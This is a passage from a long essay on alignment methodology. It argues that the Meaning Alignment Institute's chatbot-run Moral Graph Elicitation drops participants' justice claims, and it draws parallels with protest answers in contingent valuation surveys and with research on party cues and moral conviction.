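The slogan is a claim against other people, because it means that the state, a husband or a church may not decide for the woman. The suggested value is an observation about decisions in general and doesn't require anyone to leave the choice to her. An opponent of abortion could accept it and even use it to warn the girl that she might regret having one.

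Real participants kept more than this. One criterion that Klingefjord and colleagues quote from the trial is whether ChatGPT can encourage the girl to make her own choice "without imposing any other agenda". This still restrains the chatbot, but no one else, so a woman whose state has banned abortion could not use it against the state.

Both sides lose their claim, but the pro-choice side loses less. In the conversation with the girl, the pro-choice participant still gets roughly what she wanted, which is for the girl to decide. The participant in the transcript wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl not to have an abortion, but her branch of the graph also ends with the girl deciding. Although the interviewer applies the same rule to both, a method that looks for criteria in a person's own choices suits people who think the choice is the girl's to make.

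Klingefjord and colleagues might reply that autonomy did well because the people who knew most about the subject valued it. To test whether the values of people with expertise rise in the graph, they used a prompt to find conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. These 60 conversations contained 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in about 13 of them (22%). It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes alone.

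This is decent evidence that PageRank can rank a value higher than a simple count would. It is less clear that it favored expertise. The woman in the transcript had once been ready to have an abortion, so the prompt may have classified her as an expert too, and her experience led her to the opposite conclusion. The people with experience plainly disagreed, with 20 values in 60 conversations, and "Informed Autonomy" was their most common answer.

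### Advice to one person

The best defence of the trial is that the chatbot asked how ChatGPT should advise one person, not what the law on abortion should be. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values ChatGPT should use in its reply, "despite having different views about abortion itself", so it doesn't claim to have resolved the larger dispute. A frightened girl needs to know whom she can talk to, and a chatbot that called her a murderer might do harm even by the standards of people who oppose abortion. Many counsellors with firm views on abortion hold them back at work without giving them up.

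The participant never mentioned legislation in the interview. She answered the question by saying what the girl should hear, and she supported that advice with a claim about the child. Asking only for advice excludes a demand for a new statute but still allows a claim about a third party, since advice often depends on one. For example, someone who asks a friend whether to read her daughter's diary should expect to hear about the daughter.

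The comparison with counsellors gives developers a reason to reject the participant's advice, since a product that serves people of every conviction should perhaps not tell any of them that abortion is murder. If that is the reason, the designers could record her view as she stated it and openly decline to train the model on it. Instead, the card makes it look as if she had asked for something else.

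### Scoring first answers for ideology

To learn whether participants with strong political commitments felt that the interview had misrepresented them, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate how ideologically motivated each participant's first message was, from 1 to 5. The prompt listed three signs of ideology: echoing political slogans or talking points while ignoring the specifics of the question, including "strong normative judgments about the lives of others", and trying to persuade the reader.

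They used the scores for analysis only. A high score didn't disqualify anybody or remove an answer from the graph.

The scores still show what the designers counted as ideology. The sign about slogans fits their complaint that people repeat formulas without thinking. The sign about strong judgments covers a large part of ordinary morality. "A father may not beat his children" is a strong normative judgment about the lives of others, and so are most claims that one person is wronging another. That sign also doesn't match the paper's own definition of ideology, since condemning the father doesn't justify a social order. The sign about persuasion could apply to anyone who gives reasons for a view.

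The abortion question makes the problem worse. The girl asks what she should do, so anyone who answers her directly has to make a judgment about her life. Participants who write "keep the baby" or "end the pregnancy" risk a high score, however carefully they have thought about it, while "help her think it through" may avoid one. The woman in the transcript made a strong claim on behalf of a third party and wanted the girl to act on it. That is enough for two of the three signs, so her high score is not evidence that she borrowed her opinion.

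Klingefjord and colleagues then sorted participants' first messages into three groups, from not ideological to very ideological, and compared the groups' answers to a survey question: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" They found no correlation between how ideological a participant's first message was and how that participant answered.

The result is good evidence that most of these participants didn't feel the chatbot was trying to convert them. It is weaker evidence that the cards preserved what they had said. Since 89.1% of all participants felt well represented, there was little dissatisfaction for the scores to explain. In addition, the question was whether the values express something the participant cares about, and a card can do that while omitting the point of the first message.

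### What the participants endorsed

The other survey results were also favourable. For the questions with a five-point scale, Klingefjord and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as agreement.

| Result | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% | Completion of the interview |
| Felt well represented | 89.1% | Whether the values expressed what they care about |
| Felt well represented by a merged card | 95% | The fit of a card that also stood for other people's values |
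| Found their value's position fair | 89% | Their own card and two of its neighbours |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% | Their attitude to the others |
| Learned about the values of others | 70.3% | What they took from the process |

The most quoted figure is the 89% who found the outcome fair, but descriptions of it vary. The paper's main text says participants saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix says 89% of those whose value was judged less wise endorsed the winning value over their own. The abstract says 89% thought the final moral graph was fair, and Edelman and colleagues later write that 89% agreed both the process and the output were fair.

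These are different findings. A losing candidate can accept that the count was fair and still think she was the better candidate. Only the appendix's version would mean that participants had come to prefer another value to their own. The main text is the safest guide because it describes most exactly what participants saw. In that description, they judged the position of one card among three, though the whole graph has 85 cards.

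We also don't know whether the woman in the transcript preferred "Faith-anchored personal growth" to her own card. Klingefjord and colleagues say that most users who started with an ideological response were impressed by the winning value in their branch, but the 89% they cite as support isn't specific to those users.

The larger problem is that a participant's endorsement can show that a card is accurate, but not that it is complete. The woman in the transcript did care about living by her religion, so she could have honestly told the survey that her card expressed what she cares about. Her claim about the child would still be missing from the graph.

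The Meaning Alignment Institute makes a stronger claim, that people endorse the cards as representing what they care about even more than their first responses did. But the survey question about representation doesn't mention the first response. If participants had compared the two and preferred the card, that would strongly support the method, because it would suggest that the first response was a less accurate record of what they care about.

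Approval is also easier to get at the end of an interview. The participants were doing a paid task, and the chatbot was polite and kept asking. The woman in the transcript qualified her approval, then refused it, then qualified it again, and the chatbot treated her last answer as a submission. Presumably she is among the 97% of participants who reached a values card.

The institute cautions that participants judged only the process, since no model trained on the graph existed for them to try. It expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people disagree with. This matters especially for justice claims, because a participant may not notice that hers is missing until she hears the advice ChatGPT gives to somebody else.

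Participants' votes are another hint about what the cards preserve. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants some cards written for the question they had picked and some written for the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply to their question. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and those from the other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the cards generalise to new situations, as they want an alignment target to do.

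The same result would appear if the interviews had removed what was specific to each question. A card reading "Help people find someone wiser to talk to" is as useful for a parent as for a pregnant girl, but one reading "The child has a right to live" is no help with homework and would probably have done badly in this test outside the abortion question. The figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, partly because the software picked cards that resembled the participant's own value.

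The graph has little conflict and only one small cycle, and this is ambiguous in the same way. The institute reports that 71 potential edges had enough votes, and that it dropped only two of them because participants disagreed about which value was wiser.

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two control studies on Pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Each had 300 participants representative of the United States. One repeated a public consultation by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and asked participants to help pick rules for a chatbot. The other asked about the Christian girl and began with the first 25 responses from the researchers' own trial. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

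This comparison is informative about how people felt, and it supports the claim that they like the process. But someone who has spent 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer and received a card about herself has good reason to feel better represented than someone who voted on strangers' statements. We can't tell from her satisfaction which method kept more of what she said. The second control study came close to testing that, because it showed voters 25 unfiltered first answers from the trial. Klingefjord and colleagues used it to compare survey answers. They could also have compared those 25 answers with the cards from the same interviews to see which claims were missing.

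An outsider might still do this for the whole trial. The institute released data on the participants' contributions along with the graph, and it says an outside group can audit the step from chat to card.

### After the trial

The Meaning Alignment Institute saw the trial as a first step. In October 2023 it planned a global run with 100 questions instead of three and needed $50,000 to do it. It then planned to fine-tune a version of ChatGPT on the larger graph and test whether people preferred it. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph.

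That graph seems to have been synthetic. In its list of research projects, the Meaning Alignment Institute describes the work as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for fine-tuning an open model. In *Wise AI*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord planned to generate training data from the same theories of moral learning and to have crowd workers evaluate the finished model. In his final report there, he gave no results and wrote that the money had come from other sources.

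In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a model built on a small open model from Meta. To make the training data, the institute collected and generated harmful, heavy and exploratory questions. It then used a chain of prompts to have a language model reason about each user's situation, identify what to attend to, and answer on that basis. WiseLLama-8B marks the passages in its replies that a particular value inspired, so a user can see which considerations it is supposed to be acting on. Its documentation doesn't mention the 500 participants or their 85 values, and there is no accompanying paper. If a language model supplied the values, no participant could object to a card the way the woman in the transcript did.

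The Meaning Alignment Institute has since moved on to other subjects, including proposals for an economy after human-level AI and for aligning institutions together with AI systems. None of the posts it lists up to February 2026 has a title announcing a second round of interviews. The institute is still interested in structured values, though. In its February 2026 post *Model Integrity and Character*, it praises Anthropic's new constitution for Claude for breaking honesty down into components much like attentional policies, but regrets that the constitution has no formal account of what makes something count as a value.

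It is not known whether a model trained on such values would satisfy the people who supplied them. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether values elicited as attentional policies can reliably guide an AI system in ways that users would endorse.

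## Protest answers in environmental surveys: fairness objections dropped from the data

Environmental economists faced a similar problem decades before anyone interviewed the public about what values a chatbot should have, and many of them count the answers they exclude. Their method, contingent valuation, puts a price on things that nobody sells, such as a clean river. Researchers describe an improvement, ask people what they would pay for it, and use the answers to estimate what it is worth to the public. A government can then compare that value with the cost.

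*Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea* (Uehara, Tsuge and Ota, 2018) compares two such surveys, from 1998 and 2015, about a damaged coastal sea in western Japan. Each respondent saw one of six amounts, from 500 to 30,000 yen, and said whether they would donate it to a conservation fund. Fewer people agree as the amount rises, and the researchers calculate average willingness to pay from how quickly agreement falls.

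Some respondents rejected the question. They wrote that the private companies and municipalities responsible for the destruction should pay, or that the money should come from taxes because everyone should bear the cost of a public good. Both are claims about who owes what. Economists call such replies protest answers and commonly remove them before calculating the average.

### Which refusals count as protest

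Analysts usually ask everyone who offers no money to explain why. They count "I cannot afford it" and "I do not care about this issue" as true zeros. Protest answers include objections to the proposed way of raising the money and to paying at all. Jorgensen, Syme and colleagues (1999) explain in *Protest Responses in Contingent Valuation* that analysts routinely remove these answers on the assumption that they don't show people's "true" values.

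But people protest for different reasons. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 people in Germany how much more they would pay for eggs and meat if farmers treated animals better, for example by giving pigs more space. They classified five of the listed reasons as protest. The table gives each reason's share of the answers from respondents who gave a protest reason and bid zero on at least one of the four questions. The last column shows which reasons are justice claims.

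| Reason | Share of answers | Justice claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare is a moral question that money cannot regulate | 20.8% | Possibly, but it names nobody who must act |
| The government should deal with it, not me | 13.5% | Yes |
| The question is too difficult, or I need more information | 10.1% | No |
| I can expect animal welfare and should not pay for it | 2.7% | Yes |
| It is unfair to ask me to pay | 0.5% | Yes |

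Many of the group's other answers were free text or ordinary reasons for paying. An analyst who deletes the whole group therefore loses both people who wanted more information and people who thought the state should act.

Fairness has long been one of the main explanations for protest. Jorgensen, Wilson and Heberlein (2001) point out in *Fairness in the Contingent Valuation of Environmental Public Goods* that people who refuse to pay may still value the good but think someone else should pay for it. Jorgensen and Syme, who studied stormwater pollution in *Protest responses and willingness to pay*, treat a person's attitude toward paying as a possible separate influence on the decision. In *The role of uncertainty in the relationship between fairness evaluations and willingness to pay*, Jorgensen, Syme and Nancarrow (2006) draw on a theory that people judge a policy by its fairness when they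 don't know whether they can trust the authority in charge.

The wording of the question may provoke the protest. Collins and Rosenberger (2007), who studied the restoration of a polluted watershed, expected respondents to ask, "Why should I pay to clean up a problem that someone else created?" They considered asking instead how much money people would accept as compensation, and noted that the two questions produce very different values. Offering compensation treats respondents as having a right to clean water rather than as customers for it. A survey that asks only what people would pay therefore presupposes that they don't hold this right, and respondents who disagree can express that only through a protest answer.

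### Who drops out of the average

*Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) provides the standard estimate of how common protest answers are, based on 254 samples from 157 studies. Uehara and colleagues cite its average protest rate as 17.69%, with a median of 16.13% and a range from zero to 59.28%. Surveys that proposed an entrance fee had more protesters, but many other survey features made no significant difference.

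Later studies show a similar spread. *A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys* (Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff, 2010) lists ten surveys in which the share of protest answers ranges from 3.1%, for safer chicken fillets, to 55.7%, for protecting the Wadden Sea from rising water. *Valuing an urban marathon as a public sport service*, a study of the Seoul marathon, excluded 180 of 1,250 answers (14.4%) because respondents objected to a tax or distrusted the local government.

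These shares depend heavily on how protest is defined. Frey and Pirscher found a share of 8.7% when they counted only people who gave a protest reason and bid zero, and 32.3% when they included people with a protest reason whatever their bid. Most people with a protest reason had therefore offered some money, and many surveys would never have asked them for their reasons. For example, a shopper may pay extra for eggs while believing that the law should stop farmers from killing male chicks. Her answer stays in the data, but as a price rather than a claim about the law.

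In the Japanese surveys, average willingness to pay for restoring the coastline changed by only 0.4% between 1998 and 2015 among people living away from the coast, while the share of protest answers in this group rose from 25.8% to 41.6%. A ministry that saw only the average would conclude that opinion had hardly changed. In 2015, 54% of these protesters said that they supported the projects but didn't think they personally needed to take responsibility for funding them. Some of the rise may come from a change in who answered, since the share of people in Japan with internet access grew from 13.4% to 83.0% over those years. Some of those who declined responsibility also weren't making a justice claim, but preferred to spend the money on nature closer to home.

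Removing protesters changes the makeup of a sample if they differ from other respondents, though there seems to be no single type of protester. Uehara and colleagues found that protesters had lower incomes in Japan, as did Frey and Pirscher in Germany and Mørkbak and colleagues across their ten surveys. *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys* (Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen, 2014) extended the analysis to 38 samples, and the effect of income was no longer statistically significant. Older people and parents were still more likely to protest, but Frey and Pirscher's zero-bidding protesters were younger than the other respondents.

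Even within the German survey, two quite different groups were especially prone to protest. One was mostly men who cared less about the environment and ate meat often, and the other was altruistic people, often students, who considered animal rights important. Removing both groups for the same reason makes little sense if the aim is to learn what the public thinks farmers or the state should do.

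### The case for leaving them out

Economists have a good reason not to count a protest as zero. Someone who writes that the polluter should pay has not said that the river is worthless to her, so recording her value as zero misreports her view. Frey and Pirscher found that very few zero bids came from people who said animal welfare was not a goal of theirs. Analysts who treated all these bids as true zeros would have wrongly concluded that many people who cared about animals placed no value on their welfare.

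Some protests may also be excuses. Mørkbak and colleagues suggest that people who feel they ought to pay, but don't want to or can't, may prefer to give a reason that sounds better than lack of money. This could explain why poorer respondents protest more often. Poorer people may also find it unfair to pay for damage done by richer companies, and researchers can't distinguish the two explanations using a short list of reasons.

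The defence is a good argument against counting protests as zero, but removing them also relies on a hidden assumption. Suppose the 1,070 respondents who remained in the Seoul study would pay an average of $10, an invented figure. Counting the 180 protesters as zeros would lower the average to $8.56. If the researchers leave them out and the city multiplies $10 by its number of households, it assumes that the protesters would also pay $10. But they had refused to pay in this way, some because they didn't trust the local government to carry out the plan.

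Brouwer and Martín-Ortega (2012), in *Modeling self-censoring of polluter pays protest votes in stated preference research*, tested this assumption for people who protest because they think the polluter should pay. They used a statistical model that jointly estimates whether someone takes part in the valuation and how much they bid. The two were correlated, so participants' bids were not a reliable guide to what the protesters would have bid. They call simply removing the protests "indefensible". Their concern was practical, because European law on environmental liability makes polluters pay for damage, and courts may need a value for what the public has lost. It would be odd to calculate that value from a sample that excludes everyone who said the polluter should pay.

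The American philosopher Mark Sagoff had a more basic objection to these surveys, based on a distinction between what people want as consumers and what they judge right as citizens. In his best-known example, he asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed skiing there, but nearly all thought the resort should not be built. Sagoff considered these answers consistent because a wish to ski is a preference, while the belief that the valley should stay wild is a judgment that others can dispute with reasons. He thought it a category mistake to settle such a dispute by asking what each side would pay.

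Frey and Pirscher excluded 325 vegetarians and vegans from their survey analysis because these respondents don't buy meat. Vegetarians wouldn't pay extra for pork as consumers, but as citizens they may have firmer views than anyone else in the sample about what farmers owe pigs.

Sagoff's distinction also affects which answers count as protests. *Market Models, Protest Bids, and Outliers in Contingent Valuation* (1994) notes that analysts have to decide whether to model their survey on a private market or a political one. If they choose a private market, "the polluter should pay" is the wrong kind of answer, because shoppers aren't asked who ought to be buying. If they choose a political one, the same answer is a reason to vote no, and nobody discards a referendum vote because the voter objects to who would bear the cost.

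A government that can fund only one project, such as cleaning up a river or building a hospital, needs to know how much people value each. The claim that someone else should pay for both doesn't help it choose, so the valuation is worth doing. But the valuation measures only how much an improvement is worth to people. The government also has to decide who will pay, and protesters are often the respondents who have views on that.

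Researchers have no agreed procedure for handling protest answers. Meyerhoff and Liebe found that most studies didn't adequately report how they identified these answers or what they did with them. Some researchers redesign the survey to try to prevent protest answers, while others delete them. Atherton's *Capturing public views* draws on two weekends of workshops about water pollution in England and Wales to argue that surveys meant to inform policy should deal better with who bears the cost.

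A sensible minimum is to ask all respondents for their reasons, report how many gave each one, and publish the estimate with and without the protesters. Frey and Pirscher did this. Removing protesters who bid zero raised the four averages in their data by a modest 4% to 8%. Publishing both estimates doesn't replace reporting the reasons, because only the reasons show that someone thought the government should act.

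### What language models leave out of summaries

Contingent valuation studies usually report how many protest answers they excluded. Moral Graph Elicitation produces almost no visible protest, because nearly everyone finishes with a values card. But a language model rewrites what participants say, so a claim can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

The best evidence on this concerns summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarize public opinions about technology, social media and policy. The researchers trained a smaller model on human ratings to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each summary represents a given person's opinion.

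The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented self-described minorities less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to identify opinions with unusual content, and most models represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 and 0.04. For randomly chosen opinions, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

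These gaps are small, but the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models also differed by less than 0.1. The scoring model is imperfect too, with a correlation of about 0.48 with human judgments. The larger limitation for justice claims is that an unusual opinion need not be political, as in the example of a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. On tariffs, the software was meant to catch unusual reasoning, including ideological arguments that departed from the usual economic ones. That is closer to the concern here, but the researchers didn't count claims about rights or fair shares separately.

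*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, a position paper from September 2026, cites these results as a fairness problem for policy and recommends that developers evaluate the quality of deliberation rather than user satisfaction. That recommendation also applies to interviews, because a participant can be satisfied with a card that omits her claim. An interviewer may lose more than a summariser because it also chooses the next question, which influences what people say next.

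*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) proposes using language models to help marginalised groups turn personal stories into structured arguments that decision makers will understand. Moral Graph Elicitation instead starts with a person's position and asks for a story. If a tenant can only describe her eviction, a model might help her say which rule was unjust and who should change it. The proposal is untested, and a model that writes people's arguments for them could make claims they didn't intend.

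### An audit for interview methods

Researchers could measure whether an interviewer drops justice claims. Based on the contingent valuation literature, they could record the reasons people give, count how many are left out, and compare the people whose reasons were left out with the rest. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a team interviews 400 people, half of them on the political left and half on the right. Coders mark every justice claim and personal value in each participant's first statement. Other coders mark the finished values cards without seeing the first statements, because someone who has just read "the state must protect tenants" will easily read that claim into a card about caring for neighbours. A third group compares the two sets of marks and decides whether each claim on a card is the same as one in the participant's statement. A justice claim counts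 as found only if the card still shows who owes what to whom.

Participants may also change their minds during an interview, which would not be a flaw in the method. So at the end, the team shows them their first statements and leaves out any claim or value they no longer hold.

| Invented example | In first statements | Found on cards | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice claims, left | 80 | 20 | 75% |
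| Justice claims, right | 80 | 28 | 65% |
| Justice claims, all | 160 | 48 | 70% |
| Personal values, left | 120 | 96 | 20% |
| Personal values, right | 120 | 96 | 20% |
| Personal values, all | 240 | 192 | 20% |

A 70% loss rate for justice claims would mean little by itself, since any short record leaves things out. If the method merely shortened what people said, it should lose justice claims and personal values at about the same rate. Here the loss rate is 50 percentage points higher for justice claims, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41 to 59 points if we treat the claims as independent. That difference would be strong evidence that the method filters out justice claims.

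The 10-point difference between left and right is much less certain. With only 80 claims on each side, the interval runs from about −4 to 24, so the method may treat both sides alike. The team would need roughly 325 justice claims from each side to have a good chance of detecting a difference this large. The comparison is still worth planning for. *The Role of Cultural Worldviews in Willingness to Pay for Environmental Policy* reports that people's willingness to pay can vary with their worldview and depends on what caused the damage, so a rule about acceptable answers could easily affect one political group more than another. Even equal loss rates wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, because a side that expresses more of its convictions as justice claims would lose more of them.

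The coders also make mistakes, which the team could measure by hiding 40 first statements with known justice claims, unchanged, among the cards. If the second group of coders overlooks the claim in four of them, it probably misses about a tenth of the justice claims that survive, and a measured loss rate of 70% should be corrected to about 67%. The team should also report results for both a narrow and a broad definition of a justice claim, because Frey and Pirscher's figures changed so much with the definition of protest.

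Coders could record whether each lost claim was lost through exclusion, translation or narrowing. After participants have voted on the cards, a second count would show how many of the remaining claims were outvoted. The developers could then build one alignment target from the cards alone and another that also includes the lost claims in their original words. They could train a model on each target and publish both models' answers to questions about topics such as rent or policing.

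## Welfare policies under party labels: whether political positions are people's own

Even if an audit showed that interviewers drop justice claims, defenders of the filter could answer that participants never really held those claims. If people take their political positions from a party, an interviewer who sets those positions aside loses little that is the participants' own. The strongest evidence for this view comes from four experiments in the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003).

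### One welfare policy, two parties

Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who felt strongly about welfare, and told them he was studying memory for the news. Each read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. Some read about a generous policy that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps, day care and two years of college tuition. Others read about a strict policy that paid $250 a month, with partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. No real American programme at the time was more generous than the first or stricter than the second.

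In one version of the report, 95% of House Democrats and 10% of Republicans supported the policy, and in the other these percentages were reversed. Both versions included invented quotes from politicians on both sides.

The students then rated their support from 1 to 7. Liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats supported the policy and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives averaged 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Both gaps are more than twice the typical spread of answers among like-minded students who had read the same report. Whether the policy was generous or strict had no significant effect on how liberals and conservatives differed. The highest average in the experiment, 6.13, came from conservatives rating the generous policy with Republican support.

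Cohen then tested what students thought of the policies without party labels. In his second experiment, 54 liberals each read one of the policies, and in the third, 31 conservatives compared slightly altered versions of both.

| Students | Policy | No party named | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Generous | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans in favour) |
| Liberals | Strict | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats in favour) |
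| Conservatives | Generous | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans in favour) |
| Conservatives | Strict | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats in favour) |

Without party labels, liberals and conservatives each preferred the policy that fit their ideology. Adding the labels reversed their preferences. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain this, because liberals who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as other liberals did. Careless reading doesn't seem to explain it either, because conservatives who saw the labels remembered about as many details as those who didn't.

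The students didn't think their party had influenced them much. In the first experiment, they rated the influence of the proposal's details at 5.71 out of 7, their own philosophy of government at 5.88, and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25. They thought parties influenced other people more. In the fourth experiment, liberals rated the influence of party lawmakers at 3.43 for themselves, 5.24 for the average Democrat at their school and 5.61 for the average Republican.

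These results matter for justice claims because the policy concerned distribution, namely how much the state should give poor families and for how long. A liberal student who called the strict policy unfair to the poor might have supported it if Democrats had proposed it. Anyone who takes such statements at face value risks recording the party's position repeatedly.

### The label also changed the values

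Cohen's fourth experiment creates a problem for the filter as well. He had 49 liberals read a report on a government programme that guaranteed job training and work to people on welfare. He asked them to write an editorial for or against the programme, and led them to believe that a policy institute would use it. When the report named no party, 76% wrote in favour, but when it said that Democrats opposed the programme, 71% wrote against it.

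The students who followed their party gave reasons. They pictured a different programme, one that pushed people into menial jobs, and they appealed to different values. Editorials written with the party label put more weight on helping people in need than those written without it, which balanced such help against personal responsibility.

Suppose a chatbot had interviewed these students about the values behind their positions. The first group might have received values cards about helping people become self-sufficient, and the second might have received cards about getting food to families now. Both groups would probably have approved their cards. The record would have left out the party's position, even though that position had influenced which values the students mentioned.

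Cohen chose the programme partly because it appealed to two values that liberals already held, so the party label probably changed which one they emphasised rather than giving them a new one. But Moral Graph Elicitation records what participants emphasise about a particular question, so its designers should still worry about this kind of influence.

### How much policy content matters

Cohen studied small groups of American students, who may be easier to sway than older adults. He acknowledged that liberals might resist a strict enough policy, such as one that ended all welfare, even if Democrats backed it. He expected labels to have less effect on issues like abortion and capital punishment, where people already have a settled view of the moral stakes.

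Parties also influence views about welfare outside the laboratory. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, studied two real reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted towards the measures their own parties introduced, including cuts. Liberals and conservatives reacted to party cues in much the same way in the four preregistered experiments of *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues*.

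Other research gives more weight to policy content. In 2011 the political scientist John Bullock reported two experiments in which information about a policy affected people's attitudes at least as much as party leaders' positions did. He cautioned that people rarely have such information.

According to a post on the LSE's blog (2019), Democrats in one experiment were willing to follow their party to either side of a choice between a sales tax and an income tax. They stopped once the researchers told them that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poorer people. The Democrats had adopted their party's position on a tax they knew little about, but they already had a view about who should bear the burden.

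The broadest test of arguments is *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand. They showed Americans 48 messages with arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position affected people's attitudes but didn't make the arguments noticeably less persuasive. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated the leader's position and the arguments as two separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly reproduced the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (2024), and the results held up under further checks.

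This contradicts the idea that partisans stop listening to reasons once they know where their party stands. It is consistent with Cohen's finding that a party label can reverse a preference, since a leader's position and an argument can each have an effect.

*Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* also notes that estimates of party influence vary a great deal. The large effects may partly reflect artificial experimental materials. The website PoliSciData summarises an experiment in which 12,177 Americans read real news articles with or without party cues, and the cues had mostly modest effects.

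*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. Moral Graph Elicitation asks people to reflect, but it doesn't tell them what a policy would do or who would pay for it. If the result carries over to interviews, 15 minutes of reflection may do little to separate people's views from their party's. Warning people about their bias isn't a reliable substitute for policy information, because Ferrari (2024), in *Does informing partisans about partisan bias reduce partisan bias?*, found that such warnings helped in only some conditions.

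### Moral convictions

People hold some political attitudes as matters of right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls these moral convictions. Researchers usually measure them by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs, with answers from "not at all" to "very much". They ask separately how strongly people feel about the issue and how important it is to them, because someone can care intensely about a football team without thinking that supporters of rival teams are doing wrong.

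Moral convictions differ from other strong attitudes. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, report that people see their moral convictions as universally and objectively true, and that authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on these convictions. For example, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) found that people with a stronger moral conviction about torture were better at resisting a majority that disagreed with them. People with strong moral convictions are also more likely to vote and to join protests.

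In an interview for Hidden Brain's *Moral Combat*, Skitka described how people reacted to a US Supreme Court ruling. Many who disagreed with the ruling still accepted it. Those with strong moral convictions instead judged the court by the ruling, and thought the court less fair and legitimate if it had decided against them.

This research counts against treating all political positions as borrowed, but it relies on people's own reports of why they hold an attitude, and those reports can be wrong. In Cohen's experiments, students sincerely gave their philosophy of government as the reason for positions that depended on a party label. Resistance to pressure is better evidence because it can be observed in people's behavior. However, a person can resist pressure from most of the country and still take every position from her party.

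The two bodies of research are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a view about what people are owed from a judgment about a particular bill. Cohen's students had to judge a new proposal within minutes, and a party that shares their values is a reasonable source of information about whether a proposal serves them. Many people rely on a doctor or a trade union in the same way. When Cohen named no party, liberals chose more help for poor families and conservatives chose less, so most of them apparently already had a view about distribution. That view could still be their own even if they took their position on the bill from their party.

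### Why the wording is a poor guide

Two participants might both say, "The state must not cut off a family's welfare after 18 months." One read yesterday that her party opposes the limit, and would have accepted the limit if the party had supported it. The other saw her sister lose her benefits and has argued about the rule for years, sometimes with people in her own party. A filter based only on wording has to treat them the same.

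A filter that flags slogans can do worse than that, because it can let the first participant's borrowed position through and flag the second participant's conviction. The first participant may never use a slogan. Cohen's students wrote editorials with reasons in their own words, so the filter would have let them through. The second participant may well use a slogan, perhaps because she wrote it on a placard herself.

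Klingefjord and colleagues counted strong judgments about other people's lives as a sign of ideology. This is also a poor sign, because people who hold a moral conviction think it applies to everyone. Someone who says only "I wouldn't want that limit for myself" is less likely to have a moral conviction about it than someone who says that no state may impose it. A filter that is more suspicious of claims about what any state may do is therefore likely to flag moral convictions in particular.

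### Protest as reasonable speech

People with a considered view may also choose a slogan because nobody would listen to a longer statement. Young (2001), in *Activist challenges to deliberative democracy*, made the case for such speech in an imagined dialogue between an activist and a deliberative democrat, who believes that citizens should settle disputes by giving reasons to the people they disagree with. Levinson (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and Justice*, notes that both characters are committed to social justice but disagree about what it requires of a good citizen.

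Young's activist first objects that deliberation excludes people. Officials and business leaders often make decisions behind closed doors, while the people who will bear the consequences can only stand outside, where chanting is easier to hear than argument. Letting them in helps, but people with money and training will still be better prepared. Those who set the agenda may also take for granted the institutions that caused the problem, and the usual vocabulary can make complaints about those institutions sound naive. Young concluded that protesters can be reasonable without joining the discussion, because they are still trying to tell the public about an injustice and persuade people to oppose it.

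Suppose a county holds a hearing on whether welfare should end after 18 months or 24, and a mother shouts, "Stop punishing the poor!" She is objecting to the choice itself, like the people who refused to say what they would pay for a clean sea. If an interviewer asks what she personally cherishes, she may say she values patience with struggling parents, and the officials could take that as support for 24 months.

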